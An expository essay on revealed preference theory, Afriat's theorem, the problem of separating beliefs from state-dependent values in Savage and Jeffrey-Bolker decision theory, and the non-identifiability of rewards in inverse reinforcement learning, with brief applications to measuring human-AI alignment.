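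*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines a purchased basket as revealed preferred to every basket that would have cost the same or less at the time, and strictly revealed preferred to every basket that would have cost less. The shopper violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids any pair of purchased baskets in which the first is revealed preferred to the second and the second is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

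The weak axiom only compares baskets in pairs, so it can't rule out cycles of preference when there are more than two goods. Suppose someone buys a kilogram of apples for 2 when bananas cost 1 and cherries cost 3. Next time they buy bananas for 2, when cherries cost 1 and apples 3. Then they buy cherries for 2, when apples cost 1 and bananas 3. Each time they pass over one cheaper fruit, so apples are strictly revealed preferred to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. These preferences form a cycle, even though every pair of purchases satisfies the weak axiom.

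Hendrik Houthakker solved this problem in 1950 with the strong axiom, which forbids cycles of any length. It is slightly too strict for our purposes because it rules out a shopper who is indifferent between two baskets and buys a different one each time. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which Hal Varian named in 1982, allows such ties. It forbids any chain of purchases in which each basket is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. With only two goods, GARP is equivalent to the weak axiom.

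### Afriat's theorem

Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that we know what a shopper would buy at every possible price. Sydney Afriat asked in 1967 what we can conclude from a finite list of purchases. A utility function fits such a list if every basket bought has at least as much utility as every other basket that the shopper could have bought for the same money. (In this literature, a utility function only has to put baskets in the right order. It need not represent preferences between lotteries.)

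A function that gives every basket the same utility fits any list whatsoever, so the theorem has to exclude it. It does this by requiring preferences to be locally non-satiated, which means that for every basket there is another, as similar to it as we like, that the shopper strictly prefers. Afriat's theorem then states that for any finite list of purchases at positive prices, the following are equivalent:

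1. Some complete, transitive and locally non-satiated preference ordering fits the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. We can find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s − cost of basket t), with both costs at the prices of purchase t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the purchases.

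In the third statement, uₜ is the utility of basket t, and λₜ is how much utility each extra unit of money was worth at the time. Basket s can have more utility than basket t only if it would have cost more, and the difference can't exceed the extra cost multiplied by λₜ. A computer can check quickly whether such numbers exist. If they do, we can define the utility of any basket x as the smallest value, over all purchases t, of

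uₜ + λₜ × (cost of x − cost of basket t).

Suppose the shopper had bought the same two baskets the other way round, (4, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 4) at prices (2, 1). Each basket then costs 8, while the other would have cost 10, so neither is revealed preferred to the other and GARP holds. We can set both utilities to 8 and both λs to 1. The utility of r kilograms of rice and b kilograms of beans is then the smaller of r + 2b and 2r + b. At prices (1, 2), a basket costs r + 2b, so its utility is never more than its cost. Any basket the shopper could afford with 8 therefore has a utility of at most 8, which is the utility of the basket they bought. The same is true at prices (2, 1), where a basket costs 2r + b.

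Under a concave utility function, a half-and-half mixture of two baskets has at least the average of their utilities. The theorem's best-known consequence, described in *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019), is that assuming concavity adds nothing we could test with such purchases. Even if a shopper's actual preferences violate concavity, some concave function fits everything they bought.

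### The efficiency index

Real purchases often violate GARP, so it is useful to measure how badly. Afriat proposed an efficiency index in 1973. We choose a number e between 0 and 1, and count a basket as revealed preferred only to baskets that would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent. For strict preference, the other basket must have cost less than this amount. The index is the highest e at which the purchases still satisfy GARP. (If there is no exact maximum, it is the limit of the values that work.)

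The original shopper spent 10 on each visit and could have bought the other basket for 8. For any e above 0.8, each basket is still strictly revealed preferred to the other. At 0.8 the limit is exactly 8, so neither preference is strict and the contradiction disappears, which makes the index 0.8.

The utility function we just constructed helps to interpret this number. It gives both baskets a utility of 8. On each visit the shopper spent 10 when an equally good basket was available for 8, and so wasted 20 per cent of the money. The index measures the size of such losses, not how often they occur, so adding hundreds of consistent purchases to the shopper's list could not raise it above 0.8.

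A consumer can violate GARP without making a mistake. Dziewulski and colleagues imagine two goods that come only in whole units. At prices (3, 2) a consumer buys one unit of the first, and at prices (2, 3) one unit of the second. Choosing the more expensive good both times violates GARP. But if the consumer has 3 to spend each time, cares only about the number of units and can't use the change, each choice is as good as any other the consumer can afford. If there were something else to spend the change on, the consumer would buy the cheaper good.

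### What a perfect score leaves open

If the shopper buys the baskets the other way round, the index is 1, because at least one utility function fits both purchases. In fact, many do. One is the smaller of r + 2b and 2r + b. Another is r × b, since (4, 2) has the largest product of any basket that costs 8 at prices (1, 2), and (2, 4) has the largest at prices (2, 1). These two functions rank (4, 2) differently against a basket of 1 kilogram of rice and 7 of beans. The product is 8 for (4, 2) and 7 for (1, 7), but the smaller sum is 8 for (4, 2) and 9 for (1, 7). We can't tell which ranking is right, because (1, 7) would have cost 15 on the first visit and 9 on the second, and the shopper spent only 8 each time. Purchases at other prices could rule out one of the functions, but any finite list of purchases leaves others that rank some baskets differently.

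We can't distinguish r × b from (r × b)² by what a shopper buys, because both functions rank all baskets in the same order. They would still differ under measures such as correlation and IA. As with the traveller's three cities, we would need choices between lotteries to tell them apart.

Satisfying GARP doesn't show that someone maximises expected utility when their purchases involve risk. In an example adapted from Dziewulski and colleagues, a ticket that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads costs 2, and a ticket that pays 1 if it lands tails costs 1. Someone buys one heads ticket, though the same money would have bought two tails tickets and given them the same chance of winning twice as much. A single purchase can't form a cycle, so GARP holds, but nobody who maximises expected utility and prefers more money to less would make this purchase. Echenique surveys stricter tests that would detect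 the violation. A risk-averse person who maximises expected utility buys a larger payout for one outcome than for another only if they think that outcome is more likely or its payout costs less per unit.

A shopper can also satisfy GARP by accident. If prices never change, a basket is revealed preferred only to baskets that cost the same or less, so no chain can lead back to a more expensive one. Even a shopper who picked goods at random would then have an index of 1. A high index is evidence of consistent preferences only if prices changed enough to make a violation possible.

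### The last apple

The weak axiom also applies to choices that don't involve prices. If we choose x from a menu that contains y, we should not reject x and choose y from another menu that contains both. Amartya Sen gave the example of a polite guest who would like an apple and takes one when there are two in the bowl, but takes nothing when there is only one left. The two choices reveal opposite preferences between an apple and nothing, which violates the axiom, but they are easy to understand if we know the rule against taking the last apple.

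A menu can also provide information. In an example from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book on game theory, a diner chooses salmon over steak, but switches to steak on learning that the restaurant also serves frog's legs, presumably because a kitchen that can cook frog's legs is likely to cook steak well. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that we can't determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something other than the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

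One reply is to describe the options in more detail. Taking the last apple then counts as a different option from taking one of two, so the guest never reverses a preference. But if we can always include the menu in the description, no option appears on two menus, and no choices could violate the axiom. According to *Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (Jullien 2013), Sen thought this was a hopeless way to save consistency across menus.

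Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, offer a better solution. They specify separately which options a norm forbids on each menu, and require people to choose the best of the rest. The guest then has one stable preference for apples and obeys one rule. The test stays meaningful only if we learn the norm from something other than the choices we are testing. Otherwise we could explain any choice by saying that a norm forbade everything else. Sen is therefore still right that choices alone don't reveal norms. A host who saw the guest decline only the last apple in a bowl might reasonably conclude that the guest disliked apples.

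### What the chooser believes

Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio, but wrongly believes that it is closed. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, uses this example from the philosopher Francesco Guala to argue that choices reveal preferences only if we know what the chooser believes. He had already argued in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that economists should abandon revealed preference. He agreed with its defenders that theories should be testable, but thought that testable theories could refer to mental states.

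People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter chooses only how to vote, but we explain the vote by the voter's preferences about who wins. To predict how the same person will vote when there are new candidates, we need to know which policies they like. In a game, the first player's best move may depend on how much they like outcomes that only the second player can choose between. If a preference were just a choice, the first player would have no preferences among those outcomes, and we couldn't write down the first player's payoffs.

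We could instead define preferences by what people would choose if they could. Hausman replies that a claim about what people would choose is a prediction rather than a choice. It attributes to them a disposition to choose in a certain way if they believed they had certain options, and he regards such a disposition as a mental preference.

### Utility as a summary

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) argues that the objection from beliefs proves less than Hausman thinks. Economists need to know which options people believe they have, but preferences among those options can still be patterns in choices. Tony chose among the restaurants he thought were open, which didn't include Vesuvio, so his choice doesn't show how he ranks it. Hausman objects that Tony and Vincent then don't make the same choice, and that we can't tell from their behaviour which options each was choosing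 between.

Thoma's account requires us to include a feature in the description of an option whenever the person's belief about that feature would affect the choice. Beck objects that these are exactly the features the person cares about, so describing the options already requires information about preferences. This seems less damaging than Hausman's objection, because we can find out by experiment that people choose differently when they believe a dish is vegetarian, even if we don't know why. But the experiment works only if we know what they believe about the dish, and Thoma accepts that economists need this knowledge.

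Thoma also has a positive reason for treating preferences as patterns in choices. Suppose an agent drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm (Thoma 2021). A consistent ranking has to distinguish coffee on a quiet day from coffee before a meeting, and may need to include many other circumstances. The agent probably has no such detailed ranking in mind, and just likes coffee and wants to be calm. Thoma's *Reply to Hausman* (2023) therefore recommends attributing whatever preferences fit the agent's choices, then asking separately which mental states explain those choices.

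If preferences are only patterns in choices, they seem unable to explain any choice. "She chose coffee because she preferred it" would mean that she chose coffee because she chose coffee. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds that an explanation can work by unification, bringing many separate facts under one pattern, without identifying a cause.

Beck uses Thoma's own example to show what this leaves out. If we see the agent only on quiet days, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea summarises her choices perfectly. But it misdescribes how she decides, and it will fail on the day of her next important meeting. A summary may be enough to predict what people will buy in circumstances like those we have already seen. To expect the same pattern in new circumstances, we need some reason to think that whatever produced it will keep producing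 it.

### Alignment as similar choices

If utility functions only summarise choices, then two agents with similar utility functions make similar choices from the options we compared. We can therefore check whether a person and an AI are aligned in this sense without deciding whether the AI has anything like desires. But the result may not apply to options we didn't compare.

For example, suppose the utility of the shopper's baskets is the smaller of r + 2b and 2r + b. She buys (4, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 4) at prices (2, 1), and an assistant concludes from these purchases that she maximises r × b. At those prices, the assistant will buy exactly what she bought. But if someone offers it (1, 7) in exchange for (4, 2), it will refuse, although she would have accepted. Requiring the two to agree about every possible choice would restore the stronger definition, but no finite list of purchases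 could establish that they met it.

We also have to compare choices about the same outcomes. The utility function from Afriat's theorem assigns numbers to what a shopper takes home, so it contains the hidden "I" discussed earlier. To test whether an assistant is aligned with a shopper, we should therefore compare what it buys for her with what she would buy for herself.

Even then, the same choices may result from different preferences combined with different beliefs. If we know only that Tony and Vincent both went to Bella Napoli, one utility function can summarise both their choices. But once Tony learns that Vesuvio is open, he will go there and Vincent won't. To predict this, we would have needed to know what each of them believed as well as what he wanted.

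## Separating what an agent believes from what it values

If Tony eats at Bella Napoli, that choice alone can't show whether he likes it more than Vesuvio or just thinks Vesuvio is closed. Frank Ramsey hoped that enough choices between bets would separate beliefs from values. In 1926 he described how to use such choices to work out a person's utilities and their degrees of belief, meaning the probabilities they give to events. Leonard Savage's version, published in 1954, became the standard one. Both methods depend on an assumption about prizes that no bet can test.

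### How bets measure beliefs

Ramsey starts by looking for an event that the person thinks is as likely as not. Suppose that for any two prizes x and y, the person is indifferent between getting x if the event happens and y otherwise, and getting y if it happens and x otherwise. If p is the event's probability, the two bets have the same expected utility:

p × u(x) + (1 − p) × u(y) = p × u(y) + (1 − p) × u(x)

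If the person prefers one prize to the other, this holds only when p is 1/2, so we can use the event as a fair coin. A prize that is exactly as good as a toss-up between the best and the worst prize has a utility halfway between theirs, and further toss-ups divide the scale as finely as we like. We can then use this scale to measure other beliefs. Suppose the worst prize has a utility of 0 and the best 1. If someone is indifferent between a prize with a utility of 0.3 and a bet that pays the best prize if it rains and the worst if it doesn't, they assign rain a probability of 0.3.

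Savage described each option, or act, by what it would give the person in every possible state of the world. He inferred that someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than if it stays dry thinks rain is more likely. His axiom P4 requires that changing the prize doesn't change which event they would rather bet on. P3 requires that someone who prefers one prize to another still prefers it when receiving either prize depends on a particular event, unless they treat that event as impossible. Savage proved that if these and several other axioms hold, the person's choices maximise expected utility for some probabilities p, which are unique, and some utility function u, which is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

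However, this uniqueness holds only if each prize has the same utility in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's theory assumes this implicitly.

### When a prize is worth more in dry weather

Suppose someone is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if it doesn't. Here are two explanations, where "value" means the utility the prize adds.

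| | Probability of rain | Value in rain | Value in dry weather | Probability × value, rain | Probability × value, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Second explanation | 0.8 | 6.25 | 25 | 5 | 5 |

A bet's expected utility depends only on the last two columns, so both explanations predict the same choices. In general, suppose probabilities p and a utility function u fit someone's choices. We can replace p with any other probabilities q that don't rule out a state that p allows, as long as we multiply the utility of every prize in state s by p(s)/q(s). When we multiply by q(s) to calculate expected utility, q(s) cancels out, so every bet has the same expected utility as before.

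More demanding axioms about choice can't solve this, because both descriptions imply the same choices and so satisfy the same axioms. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that we could even attribute the same beliefs to everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms, for example that all states are equally likely, and explain every difference in their behaviour by their values. We also can't safely infer from someone's choices that they think an event is impossible. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a political expert who believes a certain candidate will win but considers this such a disaster that she would not care about any prize afterwards. She has no reason to bet on him, so anyone who inferred her forecast from her bets would get it wrong.

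Sometimes we can tell from an agent's choices that the value of a prize depends on the state. In a case that Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter, Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon, and his wife has a decision theorist offer him bets to find out what he thinks of her chances. Suppose he thinks they are even. If she lives, x pounds will have a utility of x for him, but if she dies, he will become more cautious and their utility will be √x. The first bet pays £100 if she dies. The second pays £100 if she lives and he also wins a one-in-five draw. He prefers the second, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. If the prize is £9 instead, he prefers the first, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. His preference between the bets changes with the size of the prize, which violates P4, so the decision theorist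 knows that something is wrong.

But suppose any sum of money would be worth a quarter as much to him if she died. He would be indifferent between £1 if she lives and £4 if she dies. His bets would satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and the method would give her survival a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

Savage's theory needs preferences over acts that give any prize in any state, so we can't easily avoid the problem by treating £100 with his wife alive and £100 as a widower as different prizes. Mr Smith would then have to decide how much he would value receiving £100 with his wife alive in the event that she dies.

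Ramsey required that the person not care whether the event used in place of a coin toss happens. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, objects that this assumes the problem does not arise. Even someone who meets the requirement, because they like wet and dry days equally, may find an umbrella more useful on a wet day.

Money doesn't provide a neutral standard either. Adapting an example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, Baccelli imagines that the event also determines an exchange rate. Suppose a pound will buy one crown if it rains and two if it stays dry, and someone is indifferent between winning a pound if it rains and winning a pound if it stays dry. If we assume that a pound is worth the same to them in both cases, their probability for rain is 1/2. But measured in crowns, the same bets pay one if it rains and two if it stays dry. If we assume instead that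 a crown is worth the same in both cases, and that two crowns are worth twice as much as one, their probability for rain is 2/3.

Baccelli notes that within each state the person thinks possible, the utilities change only by a positive affine transformation, so the order of the prizes and the relative sizes of the utility gaps between them stay the same. But we can't determine how a gap when it rains compares with a gap when it's dry.

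### The Jeffrey-Bolker theory

Richard Jeffrey's theory, which he published in 1965, doesn't need acts that attach arbitrary prizes to states. Instead, the agent ranks propositions by how much they would welcome the news that each is true. The desirability V of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B can't both be true, then

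V(A or B) = (P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, discusses how far such a ranking determines P and V. If one pair fits, so does any other of the form

P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

where ad − bc is positive, and cV(A) + d is positive for every proposition and equals 1 for one that is certain to be true. The first two conditions keep the ranking the same, and the third makes the probabilities add up to 1. The averages still work because P′(A) × V′(A) equals P(A) × (aV(A) + b).

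For example, suppose rain and dry weather each have a probability of 0.5, with desirabilities of 1 and −1, so that a proposition certain to be true has a desirability of 0. Setting a and d to 1, b to 0 and c to 0.6 raises the probability of rain to 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and lowers its desirability to 1/1.6 = 0.625. Dry weather now has a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of −2.5. The average desirability, weighted by probability, is still 0, and rain still ranks above dry weather. So the same ranking fits both someone who thinks rain and dry weather equally likely and someone who thinks rain more likely but would mind dry weather more.

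Jeffrey's theory leaves less room for alternative beliefs than Savage's does without the assumption about prizes. Apart from the choice of zero and unit for desirability, only c can vary, and the ratio of the probabilities of two equally desirable propositions always stays the same. In the example, c can be 0.6 only if no proposition has a desirability of −1.67 or less. If desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0 and the probabilities are unique. But the theory requires a ranking of news about things like the weather, which nobody can choose.

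### From a representation to a mind

To infer beliefs and values from bets, we have to assume that the person's preferences satisfy the axioms, that only one pair of probabilities and utilities fits those preferences, and that this pair describes what the person believes and wants. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that we therefore can't use representation theorems to determine what beliefs and desires are.

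Real preferences often violate the axioms, as in Allais's example. Meacham and Weisberg add that many people would cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. To explain this, we could say that such people enjoy a large percentage discount for its own sake. But if utility includes every bias and impulse, it is just whatever remains of a preference once we subtract belief, and the claim that people maximise it is no longer interesting.

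Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that more than one pair of beliefs and values may fit an agent's choices, even if prizes have the same value in every state. Savage's theorem singles out one set of probabilities, but people's degrees of belief might not be probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of a person whose degree of belief is 1/(1 − p) − 2 wherever Savage would attribute a probability of p. That is 0 when p is 0.5, 3 when p is 0.8, and infinite when p is 1. If this person's decision rule compensates for the difference, they will choose exactly as someone with ordinary probabilities would.

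Zynda responds that these are two notations for one state of mind, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for one temperature. On this view, only what all the representations share is real, such as the fact that someone thinks A is more likely than B. Meacham and Weisberg reply that we also need to know how much more likely the person thinks A is. We would choose instantly between betting that 2 + 2 = 4 and betting that George W. Bush is an alien, but we might hesitate between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. Zynda's view also doesn't let us say that one person is more confident than another.

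His response is even less helpful when the value of a prize may depend on the weather. The explanations in the rain table differ on whether rain is more likely than dry weather, so if only their common features are real, there is no fact about which one the person thinks is more likely. *Realism and representations in decision theory* builds on Zynda's idea but rejects that conclusion, arguing that representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

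Even if only one pair of beliefs and values fits a person's preferences, the person might not have those beliefs and values. Meacham and Weisberg imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and values of Moriarty, but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to put her there, but he still prefers to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him his old beliefs and values, which he no longer has.

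Meacham and Weisberg also answer the objection that such a mind is impossible. If it is, something must connect beliefs and values to preferences, and the theorem doesn't provide that connection. If the connection is meant to be a psychological fact, we have no evidence for it, because we have never met anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms. If we instead define beliefs and utilities as whatever the theorem assigns, most people have none, and anyone who has them maximises expected utility by definition, so advising them to do so is pointless.

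A definition of this kind can be used to summarise choices, as Thoma recommends, but not to determine which row of the rain table is true. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to start from the everyday notions of confidence and desire and let psychologists refine them.

### Lewis's principle of charity

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks how all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including everything he has ever seen and done, determine his beliefs and desires. He is asking what makes one interpretation correct, not how we could discover it. His answer relies on principles he takes to be part of our ordinary understanding of people.

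The Rationalization Principle requires us to attribute beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. Lewis spells this out as maximising expected utility, so both explanations of the rain bets satisfy the principle. The Principle of Charity requires us to attribute roughly the beliefs we would have formed from Karl's evidence, and roughly the desires that people with our basic values would have if they held his beliefs. Charity favours attributing to him a probability of rain of 0.5 if all the weather records he has seen show rain on half of all days, and 0.8 if he has just read a reliable forecast of an 80 per cent chance.

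The two halves of charity may conflict. If Karl has read that forecast but the prize is cash, his beliefs should resemble those in the second explanation and his values those in the first. Lewis accepts that cases like this may have several equally good compromises, but he denies that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved otherwise, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. He calls this a credo and doesn't argue for it.

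A test of alignment can use only part of this method, because if we assume that Karl's basic values are like ours, we assume much of what we are trying to test. We can still ask what an agent should have concluded from its evidence, and then infer its values from its bets. This works only if the agent reasons from evidence roughly as we do.

### The same bets, aligned or not

Suppose Rosa is indifferent between receiving a prize if it rains and receiving the same prize if it stays dry, while Karim would trade the whole prize if it stays dry for a quarter of its value if it rains. They may both value the prize at 10 in any weather, but Rosa thinks the probability of rain is 0.5 and Karim thinks it is 0.8. Or they may both think the probability is 0.5, but Rosa values the prize at 10 in any weather and Karim values it at 16 in rain and 4 in dry weather.

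| Outcome | Rosa's utility | Karim's, if they differ in belief | Karim's, if they differ in values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, prize | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Rain, no prize | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry, prize | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Dry, no prize | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If they differ only in belief, their utility functions are identical and the individual-alignment measure IA is 1. If they differ in values, the correlation between their utilities is about 0.76 and IA is about 0.66 (with the four outcomes weighted equally). The same problem arises for two people who would always bet alike. If the first explanation in the rain table is true of one and the second is true of the other, IA is again about 0.66.

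Comparing utilities only within each kind of weather, where the bets do determine them, would leave out the one thing Rosa and Karim disagree about, which is how to trade a prize in rain against one in dry weather. Their utilities would then agree perfectly under both descriptions, since each always prefers the prize to nothing.

An assistant that only placed Karim's usual bets for him wouldn't need to know which description is true, but one that knew more about the weather would. Suppose it knows that the chance of rain is really 0.5. If Karim is wrong about the weather, the assistant should value a prize equally in rain and in dry weather. If he wants the prize more when it rains, the assistant should value it four times as much in rain.

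### Evidence that could separate them

We cannot find out whether Rosa and Karim differ in beliefs or in values by giving them new information about the weather and seeing whether they start to agree. Suppose they see a barometer fall, which both know happens nine times as often before rain as before dry weather. By Bayes' rule, each of them multiplies their odds of rain by nine. Rosa now counts a prize in rain as worth nine times one in dry weather. If Karim differs from her in belief, his odds rise from 4 to 1 to 36 to 1. If he differs in values, his odds rise only to 9 to 1, but he still wants the prize four times as much in rain. Either way, he counts a prize in rain as worth 36 times one in dry weather, so he makes the same choices.

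Giving two agents the same information helps separate their beliefs from their values if it replaces their earlier beliefs instead of just adding to them. If both accept a forecast that the chance of rain is exactly 0.5, any difference in their beliefs about rain disappears, while any difference in their values remains. This assumes that both agents adopt 0.5 as their own probability, which their bets alone can't confirm.

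Jacques Drèze found another solution in 1961, for people who can influence the events they bet on. Suppose a caretaker can salt a path at no cost, which lowers the probability of ice from 0.5 to 0.2. She leaves the path alone if she will win a prize when it is icy, and salts it if she will win when it is clear. To attribute different beliefs to her, we would have to multiply her probability for ice by some number f and her probability for a clear path by another number g, and divide the utilities of prizes by the same numbers. Her probabilities must add up to 1 whether or not she salts the path:

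0.5f + 0.5g = 1

0.2f + 0.8g = 1

The only solution is f = g = 1, so her beliefs are uniquely determined. Baccelli's 2019 paper proves a general version of this result, which requires at least as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. He assumes that influencing the event has either no disutility for the agent or always the same disutility, and that the value of a prize in a given state doesn't depend on which bet the agent accepted.

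Baccelli also shows that the same mathematics can work for some people who have no influence over the events they bet on but violate expected utility theory. For example, a cautious person may consider several probabilities for rain and judge each bet by the least favourable one. Because they use different probabilities for different bets, we may again find only one solution. We still can't infer the beliefs of someone who maximises expected utility and can't affect the weather. Even for the cautious person, the probabilities we find may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as belief.

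We can also ask people what they would prefer if the probabilities were different. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, derive beliefs and state-dependent utilities together by requiring a person's actual preferences to be consistent with their preferences under a hypothetical set of probabilities. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, the result may still not be unique, because it depends on which hypothetical probabilities we choose. Karni and Schmeidler designed a different system that does guarantee a unique result. In the version in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), people also rank lotteries whose outcomes each combine a state and a prize.

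We could offer Karim an imaginary choice between two such lotteries. One gives him an equal chance of rain with the prize and dry weather without it. The other has the same chances of rain and dry weather, but he gets the prize only if it is dry. If the prize is worth the same to him whatever the weather, he will be indifferent. If it is worth 16 in rain and 4 in dry weather, he will prefer the first lottery. But nobody can give him a 50 per cent chance of rain, so we have to rely on what he tells us. Baccelli concluded in 2017 that any complete solution must use preferences that, like these, cannot be observed in real choices.

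Asking Karim how likely he thinks rain is would be simpler, but economists prefer bets, partly because they want to measure the beliefs that people act on. His answer helps only if he is honest and knows what he believes, and any error in it leads to an error about his values. If he reports a probability of 0.5 but acts on 0.8, we will wrongly conclude that he wants the prize four times as much when it rains as when it doesn't.

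## Recovering a reward function from a rational agent's behaviour

Suppose that the agent's beliefs about the world are correct, that it chooses optimally or errs only at random, and that we know its whole policy. The first assumption rules out mistakes like Tony's about the closed restaurant. Inferring a reward function from such behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Even in this best case, many reward functions fit the agent's behaviour.

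### What an optimal policy reveals

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to build machines that could do a task well after watching an expert. They thought a reward function often describes behaviour more briefly than a policy does.

They showed that a reward function makes a policy optimal if and only if, in every state, following the policy is at least as good as taking any other action once and then returning to the policy. When rewards depend only on the state, this condition is a set of linear inequalities, as Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an agent always spares the lake, whether it is full or thin, and gets x for a season that begins with a full lake and y for one that begins with a thin lake. With a discount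 factor of 1/2, its policy is worth 2x from a full lake and x + y from a thin one. Sparing leads to a full lake and stripping to a thin one, so the policy is optimal if 2x ≥ x + y, which means x ≥ y. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this condition, as do 1 and −1,000, and 0 and 0.

If the reward function is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal in every environment, because all policies earn the same reward. Observing an optimal agent's behaviour therefore can't prove that the agent prefers any outcome over another.

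If rewards can also depend on the action, more of them fit the agent's behaviour. The table compares the patient fisher's reward, three times the warden's reward (which is a shaped version of the fisher's), and a reward that is always zero.

| Reward | Spare full | Strip full | Spare thin | Strip thin | Best policy at this lake | Best policy with a hatchery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | always spare | always strip |
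| Warden, tripled | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | always spare | always spare |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | any | any |

The last column shows what happens if a hatchery opens and refills the lake after four strippings in five. From a full lake, always sparing is still worth 10 to the fisher, but always stripping is now worth 11. The warden still gains nothing by stripping and risks a thin lake. If we had watched the fisher and inferred the warden's reward, we would now wrongly predict that the fisher would spare the lake, and if we had inferred a reward of zero, we would have no prediction.

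This is consistent with the 1999 proof by Ng and others that potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment, because their shaping term depends on the state that actually comes next. Before the hatchery, stripping always left the lake thin, so we could build the shaping into the reward for stripping. With the hatchery, the shaped version of the warden's reward for stripping a full lake would be 5 if the lake refills and 6 if it doesn't, but the fisher lands 6 tonnes either way.

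Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed actions are better than the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. If we consider only state-dependent rewards between 0 and 1 and keep the penalty small, this rule gives 1 for a full lake and 0 for a thin one. It therefore returns the warden's reward even if we were watching the fisher. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that later work showed the rule amounts to assuming in advance that most rewards are zero.

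### Agents that choose partly at random

An agent that sometimes picks the worse action tells us more. The usual model of a noisily rational agent starts from Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where a larger λ means more randomness. We can then read off how much better one action is than another:

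Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = λ × ln(π(a|s) / π(b|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s.

Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. In dynamic discrete choice models, which John Rust used in 1987 to study when to replace bus engines, people optimise exactly but also respond to small influences that the observer can't see. Machine learning researchers usually assume instead that the agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that the two models imply the same policy when the hidden influences follow one standard distribution, so we can't tell from behaviour which model is right.

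Both fields also found the same limit. Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, showed that choices alone don't determine the rewards in these models. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described exactly what remains open. We can pick any number v(s) for each state, and there will be exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy and makes v(s) the agent's value for each state:

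r(s, a) = λ × ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

The policy determines the first term, and the rest is potential shaping with −v as the potential. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. The lake has four rewards, but the policy has only two independent probabilities, one for each state, so two numbers remain free.

With λ = 1, the noisy fisher spares the lake in 82 per cent of seasons, whether the lake is full or thin. The logarithm of 82/18 is about 1.5, so sparing is better than stripping by 1.5 in both states. If we set v to 0 everywhere, the reward is ln π(a|s), and adding a constant turns this into 1.5 for sparing and 0 for stripping. An agent with this reward, which we can call the creature of habit, likes sparing for its own sake and doesn't care about fish or lakes.

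| Reward | Seasons spared at this lake | Seasons spared with a hatchery |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 82% | 38% |
| Warden, tripled | 82% | 57% |
| Creature of habit | 82% | 82% |
| Zero | 50% | 50% |

The noise lets us reject the zero reward function, because an agent with that function would spare the lake only half the time. The other three reward functions remain possible.

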